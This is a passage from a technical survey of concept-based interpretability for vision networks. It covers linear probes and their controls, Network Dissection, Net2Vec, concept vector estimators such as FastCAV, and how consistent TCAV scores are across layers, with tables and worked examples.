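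*Probing the Probes* tested how much such cues matter for its 148 concepts, all of them objects. For each object, the researchers ran an ordinary probe on photographs without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other photographs without the object, so it never saw the object in training. When tested on the real concepts, the second probes averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

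The two probes' concept vectors were also similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

The researchers conclude that a large part of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from correlated cues. This experiment may overstate the problem, because the false positives were selected for their high scores along the ordinary probe's own vector. A second probe trained on them would partly recover that vector even if the first probe had responded only to boats and random noise.

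The researchers avoided this circularity by replacing everything around the objects in the test photographs with random images that did not contain the concept. They compared ordinary probes with "segmentation" probes, which learn from pixel labels where the object is.

| Probe | Normal photographs | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% |
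| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Segmentation, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The ordinary probes did much better on normal photographs but slightly worse on pasted images, where the background didn't help identify the object. Choosing a probe by its accuracy on normal photographs would therefore mean choosing one that relies more on the background. Part of the drop could come from the network handling pasted images badly, which might also explain why no probe exceeded 61% on them. Another possibility is that the layer holds little linearly readable information about objects apart from their surroundings.

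A linear probe's score is a sum over positions, so the researchers could also map where its evidence came from. Only 16% of the ordinary probes' positive evidence lay on the object, compared with 23% for the segmentation probes. Probes for "car" often responded to the road, and probes for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the image, possibly to detect sky. The network may also use water to recognise boats, in which case a "boat" probe that responds to water would be detecting something the network relies on, but under the wrong label.

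When researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular cue, they can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for language models, where a probe could succeed by recognising how early a state came in a chain of reasoning. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so only position remained informative. For a boat probe, we could shuffle the labels among photographs with water, and separately among those without. A probe trained on these shuffled labels could learn only that photographs with water contain boats more often. If the probe trained on the real labels did no better, detecting water would be enough to explain its score. This method works only for cues that someone has thought of and labelled.

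### The choice of images and concepts

The cues that correlate with a concept differ between collections of photographs, so the probe's training images affect what it learns. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* trained probes for the same 32 concepts on ADE20k and on Pascal, using a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The probes worked well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine similarity between the two probes' vectors for a concept was below 0.1. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

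Two probes with nearly perpendicular vectors may still detect the same thing, because many hyperplanes can separate the same images. Concept vectors can be unstable even within one collection. Testing each probe on the other collection would show more directly whether the two detect the same thing. But the choice of collection also changed the explanations that the researchers derived from labelled concepts. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The researchers recommend using images similar to those the network trained on.

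They also question the assumption that a network recognises simple concepts first and then combines them into classes. If a network identifies a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub, these should be easier to recognise than the bathroom. They compared concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted as if all were equally common. For Broden, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For CUB, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for bird species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that contributed most to its explanation, including "toilet" at 39.9% and "bathtub" at 11.1%.

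This comparison favours the classes, because a network trains on them directly, while each concept was predicted only by a linear model on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results. A network could also identify a bathroom reliably by combining many unreliable signs of toilets, tiles and mirrors. So networks may still build classes from concepts, but the result makes it risky to assume that they first recognise each concept accurately.

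The same paper tested how many concepts people can handle. The researchers recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which concepts were present in a photograph, then guess which of four classes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people found | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
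| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, mostly because 82% of people preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% chose 64. People found a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew, but their guesses about the network hardly changed. The small advantage over example images is more worrying for anyone who hopes a list of concepts will make a classifier predictable.

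### Concepts that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the layer encodes. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose its last hidden layer places these classes at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can identify every class. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, as in the example of the two wings.

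The example depends on the four groups lying in a plane. If they formed a pyramid with a triangular base, a flat surface could separate any two from the other two. A layer with 2,048 dimensions has plenty of room for such arrangements, even with 1,000 classes. The square therefore shows that a network doesn't have to make "striped" linearly separable, but it doesn't show that this failure is common.

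Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the hyperplane with a region that can have several separate parts. Their method uses a kernel, a function κ that is large when two images have similar activations. They define the concept density at a point **z** as

ρ(**z**) = (mean of κ(**z**, **z**⁺) over the positive images) − (mean of κ(**z**, **z**⁻) over the negative images)

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations of images with and without the concept. A photograph of a tiger gets a high density if its activation lies near those of other tigers, even if those of zebras are far away. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kernel draws the boundary, because it only needs to compare a new image with some of the examples.

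Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on a small handwritten-digit classifier, a heartbeat classifier, and an Inception v3 trained on the CUB bird dataset. At several layers of each network, they trained kernel and linear classifiers on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in the last layers, and their accuracy seemed to rise with depth. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the linear classifiers' difficulty in late layers to the smaller number of activations there, which makes linear separation harder. On CUB, however, some of the classifiers at two intermediate layers were not statistically significant, so a flexible boundary did not work for every concept.

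Crabbé and van der Schaar's kernel classifiers need a stricter control than the permutation test. The researchers deliberately chose concepts that each class clearly has or lacks, such as "contains a loop" for digits. A kernel classifier could recognise the cluster for each digit and memorise which clusters are labelled as having loops, just as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe memorised words. The permutation test would not reveal this, because shuffling the labels image by image also breaks their link to the digits. A better control would randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each digit from 0 to 9 and test whether the kernel classifier learned those labels too.

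Concept Gradients, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2023, also allows curved boundaries. It trains a nonlinear concept classifier *g* and uses its gradient ∇*g*, the direction in which the concept score rises fastest, in place of a fixed concept vector. If *f* is the network's score for a class, the method estimates how *f* changes with the concept as

(∇*f* · ∇*g*) / ‖∇*g*‖²

The gradient of a linear *g* is the probe's weight vector for every image, whereas the gradient of a nonlinear *g* can point in different directions for tigers and zebras.

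Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, use the network's own remaining layers as the probe. To probe the third layer, for example, they freeze everything up to it, copy all the later layers and retrain the copy to detect a concept, starting from the network's weights. They argue that if the network uses a concept, its later layers must be able to extract it, so if the copy can't learn to detect the concept, the concept can't have influenced the label.

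They tested this with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, which they trained on photographs of dogs and cats. Every photograph had the correct word, "dog" or "cat", written across it at a random size and angle, so the class was "dog" exactly when the caption "cat" was absent. To make the probe learn the caption and not the animal, they scrambled the pixels of the photographs before adding the caption.

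The researchers then compared the caption probe's outputs with the network's own outputs. They scored four possible relations between the "cat" caption and the class "dog", with 50% meaning no measurable relation. At the third layer, the copied layers gave scores of 78% for the caption's absence being necessary for "dog" and 89% for it being sufficient. A linear probe gave about the same score for all four relations, so it did not detect the relation built into the data. This shows that the linear probe missed information that the later layers could extract, although the scores are not probe accuracies.

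### How strong a probe should be

McGrath and colleagues kept their probes weak so that the probes wouldn't learn complex relationships of their own, but they describe how a weak probe can miss information that the network encodes. For example, a channel might be active on the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A probe with a strong L1 penalty may give weight only to the squares where captures are most common. It would then miss captures on other squares, even though the channel is active there too.

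Stronger probes miss less of what a layer encodes, but their success is weaker evidence that the layer encodes the concept. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's copied layers are an extreme case. A copy that begins right after the pixels is a complete AlexNet, which could learn to read the captions without help from the original network. A copy's failure isn't conclusive either, because it may have had too few examples or trained poorly.

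With such a probe, accuracy can only stay level or fall with depth, apart from differences in training. A copy that starts after the second layer includes the third, so it could keep the third layer's original weights and match the accuracy of any copy that starts after the third. The layer curve therefore shows where the network discards information about the concept, while a linear probe's curve shows where that information becomes easy to read.

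To find the layer at which concepts become readable, a linear probe is the better default, and a stronger probe is a useful check on low scores. Suppose a linear probe gets 60% for "striped" at some layer and a kernel classifier gets 90%. As a control, the kernel classifier can be retrained with each whole class randomly labelled "striped" or "not striped". If it then gets only 65%, the layer probably groups striped things together, but not in a way that a hyperplane can separate. If the kernel classifier gets 88% on the random labels, it
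 has probably memorised which animals have stripes.

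## One channel, several channels or a direction

A linear probe may detect "airplane" in a layer and pass every control without showing how the layer stores the concept. One channel might respond to airplanes and little else, or the probe might need to combine dozens of channels that each respond to other things too. This matters when comparing layers because a method that examines channels one at a time can miss a concept that a linear probe detects easily.

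### Matching single channels to concepts

Network Dissection tests each channel separately and requires no training. Bau and colleagues run the Broden images through the network and find, for each channel, the value it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the photograph and keep the pixels above that value. This gives a mask *M* of where the channel is strongly active, which they compare with Broden's mask *L* of where the concept is. The measure is intersection over union, summed over the images:

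IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

Suppose an airplane covers 400 pixels of a photograph, and the channel's mask covers 300 pixels, 200 of them on the airplane. Their union is 500 pixels, so IoU is 200/500, or 0.40. If the channel's mask also covers 100 pixels in a second photograph that has no airplane, the union grows to 600 pixels and IoU falls to 0.33.

A channel counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the concept it matches best. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels are named after. Even a channel with a low IoU, which outlines objects poorly, can be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, to recognise scenes such as runways and hangars. One channel in its last convolutional layer had an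 IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. But a threshold on the channel's highest value distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, and the network had never received an "airplane" label.

IoU is also biased against common concepts. Each channel's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels by construction, so its IoU with a colour that covers a share *p* of them can't exceed about 0.005/*p*. If a colour covers more than an eighth of the pixels, this limit is below the 0.04 needed to count as a detector, so no channel can qualify however well it responds to the colour.

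*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts by layer that don't depend on IoU. People wrote a description of the image patches that most activated each channel of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The table counts the channels whose descriptions other people confirmed.

| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
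|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Confirmed channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Layers differ in width, so shares are easier to compare than counts. Object channels make up 2% of the first layer, 9% of the second, 28% of the third, 33% of the fourth and 45% of the fifth. Colour channels fall from 38% to 5% over the same layers. This fits the usual picture that early layers detect colours and later ones detect objects, but the types overlap a lot across layers. The third layer already has 109 object channels, and the fifth still has 35 channels for colours and textures.

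Network Dissection's automatic labels show the same trend, but their quality improves with depth. Among the confirmed channels, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the human descriptions in the same layers. Broden may lack good names for what early channels detect.

In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer had channels matching 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28, 25, 9 and 8. Objects therefore peak at the end and parts slightly before it, although a difference of three parts is too small to say much about order. (These counts used a looser cut-off, 1% of positions, and masks from a segmentation model, so they aren't comparable with AlexNet's.)

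The counts also depend on the network's architecture and training task. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the channels in its last convolutional layer to 768, the layer matched many more concepts, while classification accuracy stayed about the same. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and a network trained to colourise grey images had almost no colour detectors.

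### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels match concepts only because nearly every direction in a layer does. They rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a random weighted sum of the old ones but all distances and angles between activations stayed the same. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the amount of rotation.

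So training tends to align concepts with channels. A plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes the channel axes different from other directions.

The rotation doesn't destroy information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou and colleagues checked whether a network could learn to use rotated activations. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the rest, with and without a random rotation in between. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

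Rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect how well a linear probe can do, because the probe's weights can rotate with them and keep every score **w** · **z** the same. The number of channels matched to concepts would collapse, but probe accuracy at each layer would not change. (A probe with an L1 penalty is an exception, because that penalty depends on the axes.) A low count at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the concepts. Concept whitening uses this freedom to rotate a layer so that chosen concepts fall on single axes.

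### Combining channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how much better a concept can be read from several channels than from the best single one. They keep Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold and learn one weight per channel for each concept. At every pixel, the predicted probability that the concept is present is

*p* = σ(Σ *w*ₖ*m*ₖ)

where *m*ₖ is 1 if channel *k* is above its threshold at that pixel and 0 otherwise. The predicted mask contains the pixels with *p* above 0.5. For the separate task of deciding whether a photograph contains the concept anywhere, Fong and Vedaldi average each channel over its positions and train an ordinary linear probe.

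They applied this to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels and 1,189 concepts labelled for whole photographs. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel on new images.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
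| Classifying the photograph | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations of channels beat single channels by a factor of up to four even for some colours. Combining channels improved segmentation by a factor of two to four across several networks trained with labels, and by five to six across networks trained without labels. The larger gain suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more channels.

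The combination did worse than a single channel mainly where data was scarce or objects were tiny. In principle it should never do worse, since a single channel is a combination with all other weights at zero. When classifying photographs using the last convolutional layer, the combination did worse for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training images.

Most concepts needed only a fraction of that layer's 256 channels. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained, classification stopped improving at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other types. For marking pixels, 8 channels were enough for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Later papers, such as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), have used *Net2Vec* with 16 channels as a baseline.

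A single channel can also respond to several concepts. One channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the first layer's channels were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts. The best channel for a concept doesn't respond to it reliably either, though pictures of the channel's strongest responses don't show this. For many photographs of dogs, the best "dog" channel had no overlap with the dog, often because none of its values passed the threshold.

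The single-channel results are still informative, because from the third layer on, a channel's IoU with a concept correlated significantly with the channel's weight in the combination for about 80% of concepts. In the first layer, this held for only 47%.

The list of weights is a concept vector, and it depends on the task. When the task was marking pixels, the vectors closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73. When it was classifying photographs, they were "muzzle" and "paw", at 0.73 and 0.65. A paw is good evidence that a photograph contains a dog, but most of a dog's pixels don't show its paws. Both vectors detect dogs in the same layer of the same network, so calling either one "the direction for dog" could mislead.

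### Reading a concept and writing it

Even with a fixed task and perfect data, "the direction for striped" can mean either the direction a probe uses to detect stripes or the direction in which the activations move when stripes appear. These directions generally differ, as the example of a layer with two activations shows.

Suppose that adding stripes to a picture raises *a*₁ by 1 and leaves *a*₂ alone, while brightness raises both equally.

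| Picture | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₁ − *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Stripes move the activations along (1, 0). But *a*₁ alone can't identify striped pictures, because it is higher for the bright plain picture than for the dark striped one. The best probe subtracts *a*₂ to cancel the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees from the stripe direction. The second weight is large even though *a*₂ doesn't respond to stripes.

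Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call these the decoding direction, for reading the concept, and the encoding direction, for writing it. They describe an activation as

**x** = α**s** + β**d**

where **s** is the encoding direction, α is how strongly the concept is present, and **d** is a distractor, meaning any variation unrelated to the concept. A decoding direction **w** recovers α exactly if **w** · **s** = 1 and **w** · **d** = 0. In the example, **s** = (1, 0), **d** = (1, 1) and **w** = (1, −1).

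Confusing the two can produce false conclusions about the classifier. For example, a class score that equals *a*₂ depends only on brightness. Moving along (1, 0) leaves the score unchanged, which is correct because the classifier ignores stripes. Moving along (1, −1) lowers the score because it also makes the picture darker, but the drop could be mistaken for evidence that stripes count against the class.

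### Estimating the direction

The usual concept vector is the normal to a linear classifier's boundary, and so it is a decoding direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based vector for the encoding direction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label, which gives

**h** = cov(**x**, *t*) / var(*t*)

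where *t* is the concept label. When the label is just "present" or "absent", **h** points from the mean activation of images without the concept to the mean of those with it. In the example, these means are (1, 1) and (2, 1), and their difference is (1, 0), as it should be. Brightness cancels out because it is the same on average in both groups.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the parts of synthetic birds. They took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction than the normal of a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. The SVM was better at detecting whether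 the concept was present.

The first result follows partly from the test's design, since the average change over a set of pairs is itself a difference of means. But it confirms that a classifier can detect a concept well even when its weights point in a different direction from the concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend using the classifier normal to decide whether a concept is present, as a layer-by-layer probe does, and the pattern-based vector to manipulate activations.

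A difference of means can mix in other properties that differ between the two sets of pictures. If striped pictures are brighter on average by *δ*, the difference becomes **s** + *δ***d**. In the example, *δ* = 1 gives (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). A "boat" vector computed this way would include water in proportion to how much more water the boat photographs contain. The classifier normal could still be (1, −1) here, but real probes often rely on such cues too.

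*FastCAV* takes the mean activation of the concept images and subtracts the mean of all the images, concept and random together. Since the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, the result again points along the difference of means. The method needs no iterative training. With 60 concept images and 60 random ones, FastCAV took 1.1 seconds on average to compute a vector for ResNet-50 and reached 89% accuracy, while an SVM took 135 seconds and reached 87%. Across eight networks, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than the SVM, counting only the cases where the SVM finished. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60 images per concept, because accuracy stayed high above that number.

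The FastCAV paper shows that FastCAV gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups, if activations vary equally in all directions within each group. The example doesn't meet this condition, because brightness varies only along (1, 1). Fisher's method corrects for this uneven variation by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance.

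FastCAV and SVM vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. That looks like much closer agreement than Pahde and colleagues found, but small samples may explain some of it. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples nearest the boundary. With 120 images in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, that may include nearly every image, which would make the sum resemble a difference of means. There may be too few images for the SVM to learn which distractors to cancel.

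Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions together, without concept labels. Their method groups the activations at single positions into clusters, with a linear detector for each, and rewards solutions in which each position belongs to few clusters. The detector's weights are the decoding direction **w**. The encoding direction follows from the detector's own score *z* = **w** · **x**:

**s** = cov(**x**, *z*) / var(*z*)

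This is the pattern formula with the score in place of a label. For the four pictures and **w** = (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). It works only if **w** cancels the distractors, because otherwise they enter *z* and then **s**. Another term in the training loss links uncertainty in the detectors to uncertainty in the network's predictions, to favour concepts that matter to the network. The researchers name the concepts afterwards, using Network Dissection. In tests on synthetic data with known directions, the method recovered the correct pairs. It is harder to check whether the pairs are correct in a real network.

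| Estimator | Computation | Direction for the four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier normal | Weights of a trained linear classifier | (1, −1) |
| Pattern-based vector | Covariance with the label | (1, 0) |
| FastCAV | Concept mean minus overall mean | (1, 0) |
| Encoding direction of a pair | Covariance with the detector's score | (1, 0) |

### How much the random images matter

Most of these concept vectors change when different random images are used as negative examples. For ResNet-50, *FastCAV* compared vectors from 30 random sets and found an average cosine similarity of 0.40 for the SVM and 0.82 for its own method. Part of the higher similarity is automatic, because the concept images stayed the same across sets and only the overall mean changed.

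*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* derives how fast this variation shrinks as the number of random images, *N*, grows and the concept images stay fixed. It measures the variation as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. Under mild conditions, such as random images surrounding the concept's mean in every direction, the vector from a penalised logistic regression approaches a fixed limit and its total variance falls in proportion to 1/*N*.

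In the difference of means, the concept mean is fixed and the other mean is an average over *N* independently drawn random images, so its variance is that of a single draw divided by *N*. Using ten times as many random images cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third.

The researchers checked the rate with *N* between 10 and 300, computing 50 vectors at each size and repeating the procedure ten times. It held approximately for logistic regression, SVMs and the difference of means, in several image classifiers and in models for text and tables. They also compared how much computation the methods needed on tabular data, where the difference of means was the most stable for any given amount.

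TCAV scores behave differently. A TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose class score rises when the activations move slightly along the concept vector. As *N* grew, the variance of this share often fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the levelling off to images for which moving along the vector barely changes the class score. For these images, a tiny change in the vector can turn a slight rise into a slight fall, and the TCAV score counts only whether there was a rise. Averaging over the class's images doesn't remove this variance, because they all share the same vector and can switch between rising and falling together.

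Averaging the TCAV scores from *s* independent runs, each with a separate set of random images, divides their variance by *s*. To get a stable score from a fixed number of random images, the paper therefore recommends splitting them into several sets of modest size and averaging the results, even though training more classifiers takes longer. To get a stable vector, it recommends using the difference of means with as many random images as possible.

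The 1/*N* rule applies only to the random negatives. Adding more of them won't remove a correlated cue, such as the water in a "boat" vector. A stable vector can still be entangled with related concepts or depend on where in the photograph the concept appears. Variation at a given *N* also differs between layers, so a set of random images large enough for one layer may be too small for another.

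## Testing whether the classifier uses a concept

A probe can detect "striped" in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use stripes to recognise zebras. To find out whether the zebra score depends on stripes, Kim and colleagues move the activations slightly along the concept vector for "striped" and check whether the score rises. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), doesn't require retraining the network.

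### From a gradient to a TCAV score

Suppose we cut the network at one layer. The first part turns a photograph into activations **a**, and the second part turns **a** into class scores. Let *h*(**a**) be the zebra score before softmax. The gradient ∇*h*(**a**) lists how fast this score rises as each activation increases. If the concept vector **v** has length 1, the directional derivative is

*S* = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

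This is how fast the zebra score rises when all the activations move together along **v**.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the "striped" vector is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for a zebra photograph is (0.4, −0.1), then *S* = 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. A step of 0.01 along the vector would raise the zebra score by about 0.0026. The gradient varies between photographs because the later layers are nonlinear, so TCAV repeats the calculation for many zebra photographs.

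| Zebra photograph | Gradient | *S* | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.26 | yes |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.20 | yes |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.06 | yes |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.10 | no |

The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive *S*, here three out of four, or 0.75.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of *S*, so the third photograph counts as much as the first. If *S* were −5 for the fourth, the TCAV score would still be 0.75, even though moving along the vector would lower the zebra score on average. A high TCAV score therefore means that the effect is positive for most images, but it could be tiny. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size into account.

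### Repeated runs and relative vectors

Even two sets of random photographs produce a vector with a TCAV score. To filter out such meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train a concept's vector many times, typically 500, each time with new random photographs as negatives. They use a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different test, which compares the scores from 30 concept vectors with those from vectors trained on two random sets. This avoids assuming that meaningless vectors average 0.5, although in the paper's experiments the average was often very close to 0.5.

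Passing the t-test doesn't show that a concept matters much. If the TCAV scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 500 runs would have a standard error of about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 would easily be significant. The runs also share the same concept images, so the test can't reveal a correlated cue in them, such as the water in photographs of boats.

Kim and colleagues call a vector "relative" if it contrasts similar concepts, such as striped with dotted and meshed textures. Relative vectors help when ordinary vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, point in similar directions.

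A relative score measures only how the class score responds to one concept compared with another. Swapping the two concepts reverses the vector and the sign of every *S*, so a score of 0.9 for "striped rather than dotted" implies 0.1 for "dotted rather than striped" (if no *S* is exactly zero). The class score could still rise with both textures, but faster with stripes.

### What TCAV found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to every layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and to the last three layers of Inception v3. Many results were unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the networks. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball".

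The scores also changed with depth. Texture concepts influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while the signal for race in the ping-pong class grew stronger towards the output. In one middle layer, mixed4a, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the vectors failed the significance test. In every layer that passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures tested.

Such results are hard to check because nobody knows which concepts GoogLeNet uses. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they could estimate what a network uses. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the image. They trained four networks with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At 30% noise, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

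The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that relied on captions should do worse on these than one that relied on the objects. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object. For cucumbers, what the networks relied on varied, and accuracy without captions rose with the noise. TCAV scores matched both patterns. To get a vector for the caption alone, they scrambled all the other pixels.

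They also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a class score. Fifty people recruited online looked at maps made with two methods for the networks with 0% and 100% noise, and rated how important the object and the caption were to each network. They correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

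This is good evidence against relying on those saliency maps, but it doesn't directly compare the two methods, because the participants didn't see TCAV scores. The researchers themselves compared the scores with the estimated answer.

Their last test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, the score was also relatively high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, which might explain why the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. A stronger test would be to reduce that weight and check whether the errors became less common.

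### Why layers can disagree

TCAV gives a separate score for each layer, and these scores sometimes contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues explain why this can happen even when every probe is accurate.

Let *f* be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Let **u** be the "striped" vector in the earlier layer and **v** the one in the later layer. The vectors are consistent if a step along **u** always produces a step along **v**:

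*f*(**a** + **u**) = *f*(**a**) + **v** for every input

If *f* is linear, such a **v** always exists. If *f* is ReLU, it may not. Suppose the layer has one activation and **u** = 1. Moving the activation from 2 to 3 raises the output of ReLU by 1, but moving it from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single **v** fits both cases.

The general proof uses the fact that **v** must be the same for every **a**. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives *f*′(**a** + **u**) = *f*′(**a**), so the slope of *f* repeats with every step of **u**. *f* must therefore be a linear function plus a periodic one with period **u**. A network is unlikely to contain a periodic function whose period matches its "striped" vector.

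The chain rule shows how this affects TCAV. Let *J*(**a**) be the matrix of slopes of *f* at **a**. A small step along **u** moves the later activations along *J*(**a**)**u**, so

*S* at the earlier layer = (gradient at the later layer) · *J*(**a**)**u**

If *J*(**a**)**u** equalled **v** for every photograph, both layers would have the same TCAV score. Otherwise, the earlier layer's score tests the direction *J*(**a**)**u**, which changes from one photograph to the next and may never match **v**. The two scores can then have opposite meanings even if both are calculated correctly.

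Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch for "striped" in two late layers of ResNet-50, using steps small enough to keep the activations realistic. The mismatch was smaller than for random vectors, so the two "striped" vectors had something in common. But some mismatch remained even when they optimised the later vector to remove it.

### How often the scores conflict

To test TCAV against known answers, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of synthetic images with four objects each. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Each combination of two or three properties is a class, such as "striped squares" or "solid red squares", and an image can belong to several classes. A network has to use the properties correctly to classify these images well, and their network reached 99.98% validation accuracy.

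For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence at the fourth layer and a negative one at the fifth. Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at each layer used, so poor probes don't explain the contradiction. In ResNet-50, a late layer suggested that "striped" counts in favour of both tigers and leopards, while earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. (Leopards have spots, so the late vector may partly represent patterned fur.)

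The layers usually agree. For each concept and class, the researchers checked whether the significant layers fell on the same side of the average for random vectors. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements, and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, so about 92% and 93% of layers were on the majority side. But 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

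### Entangled concepts and position

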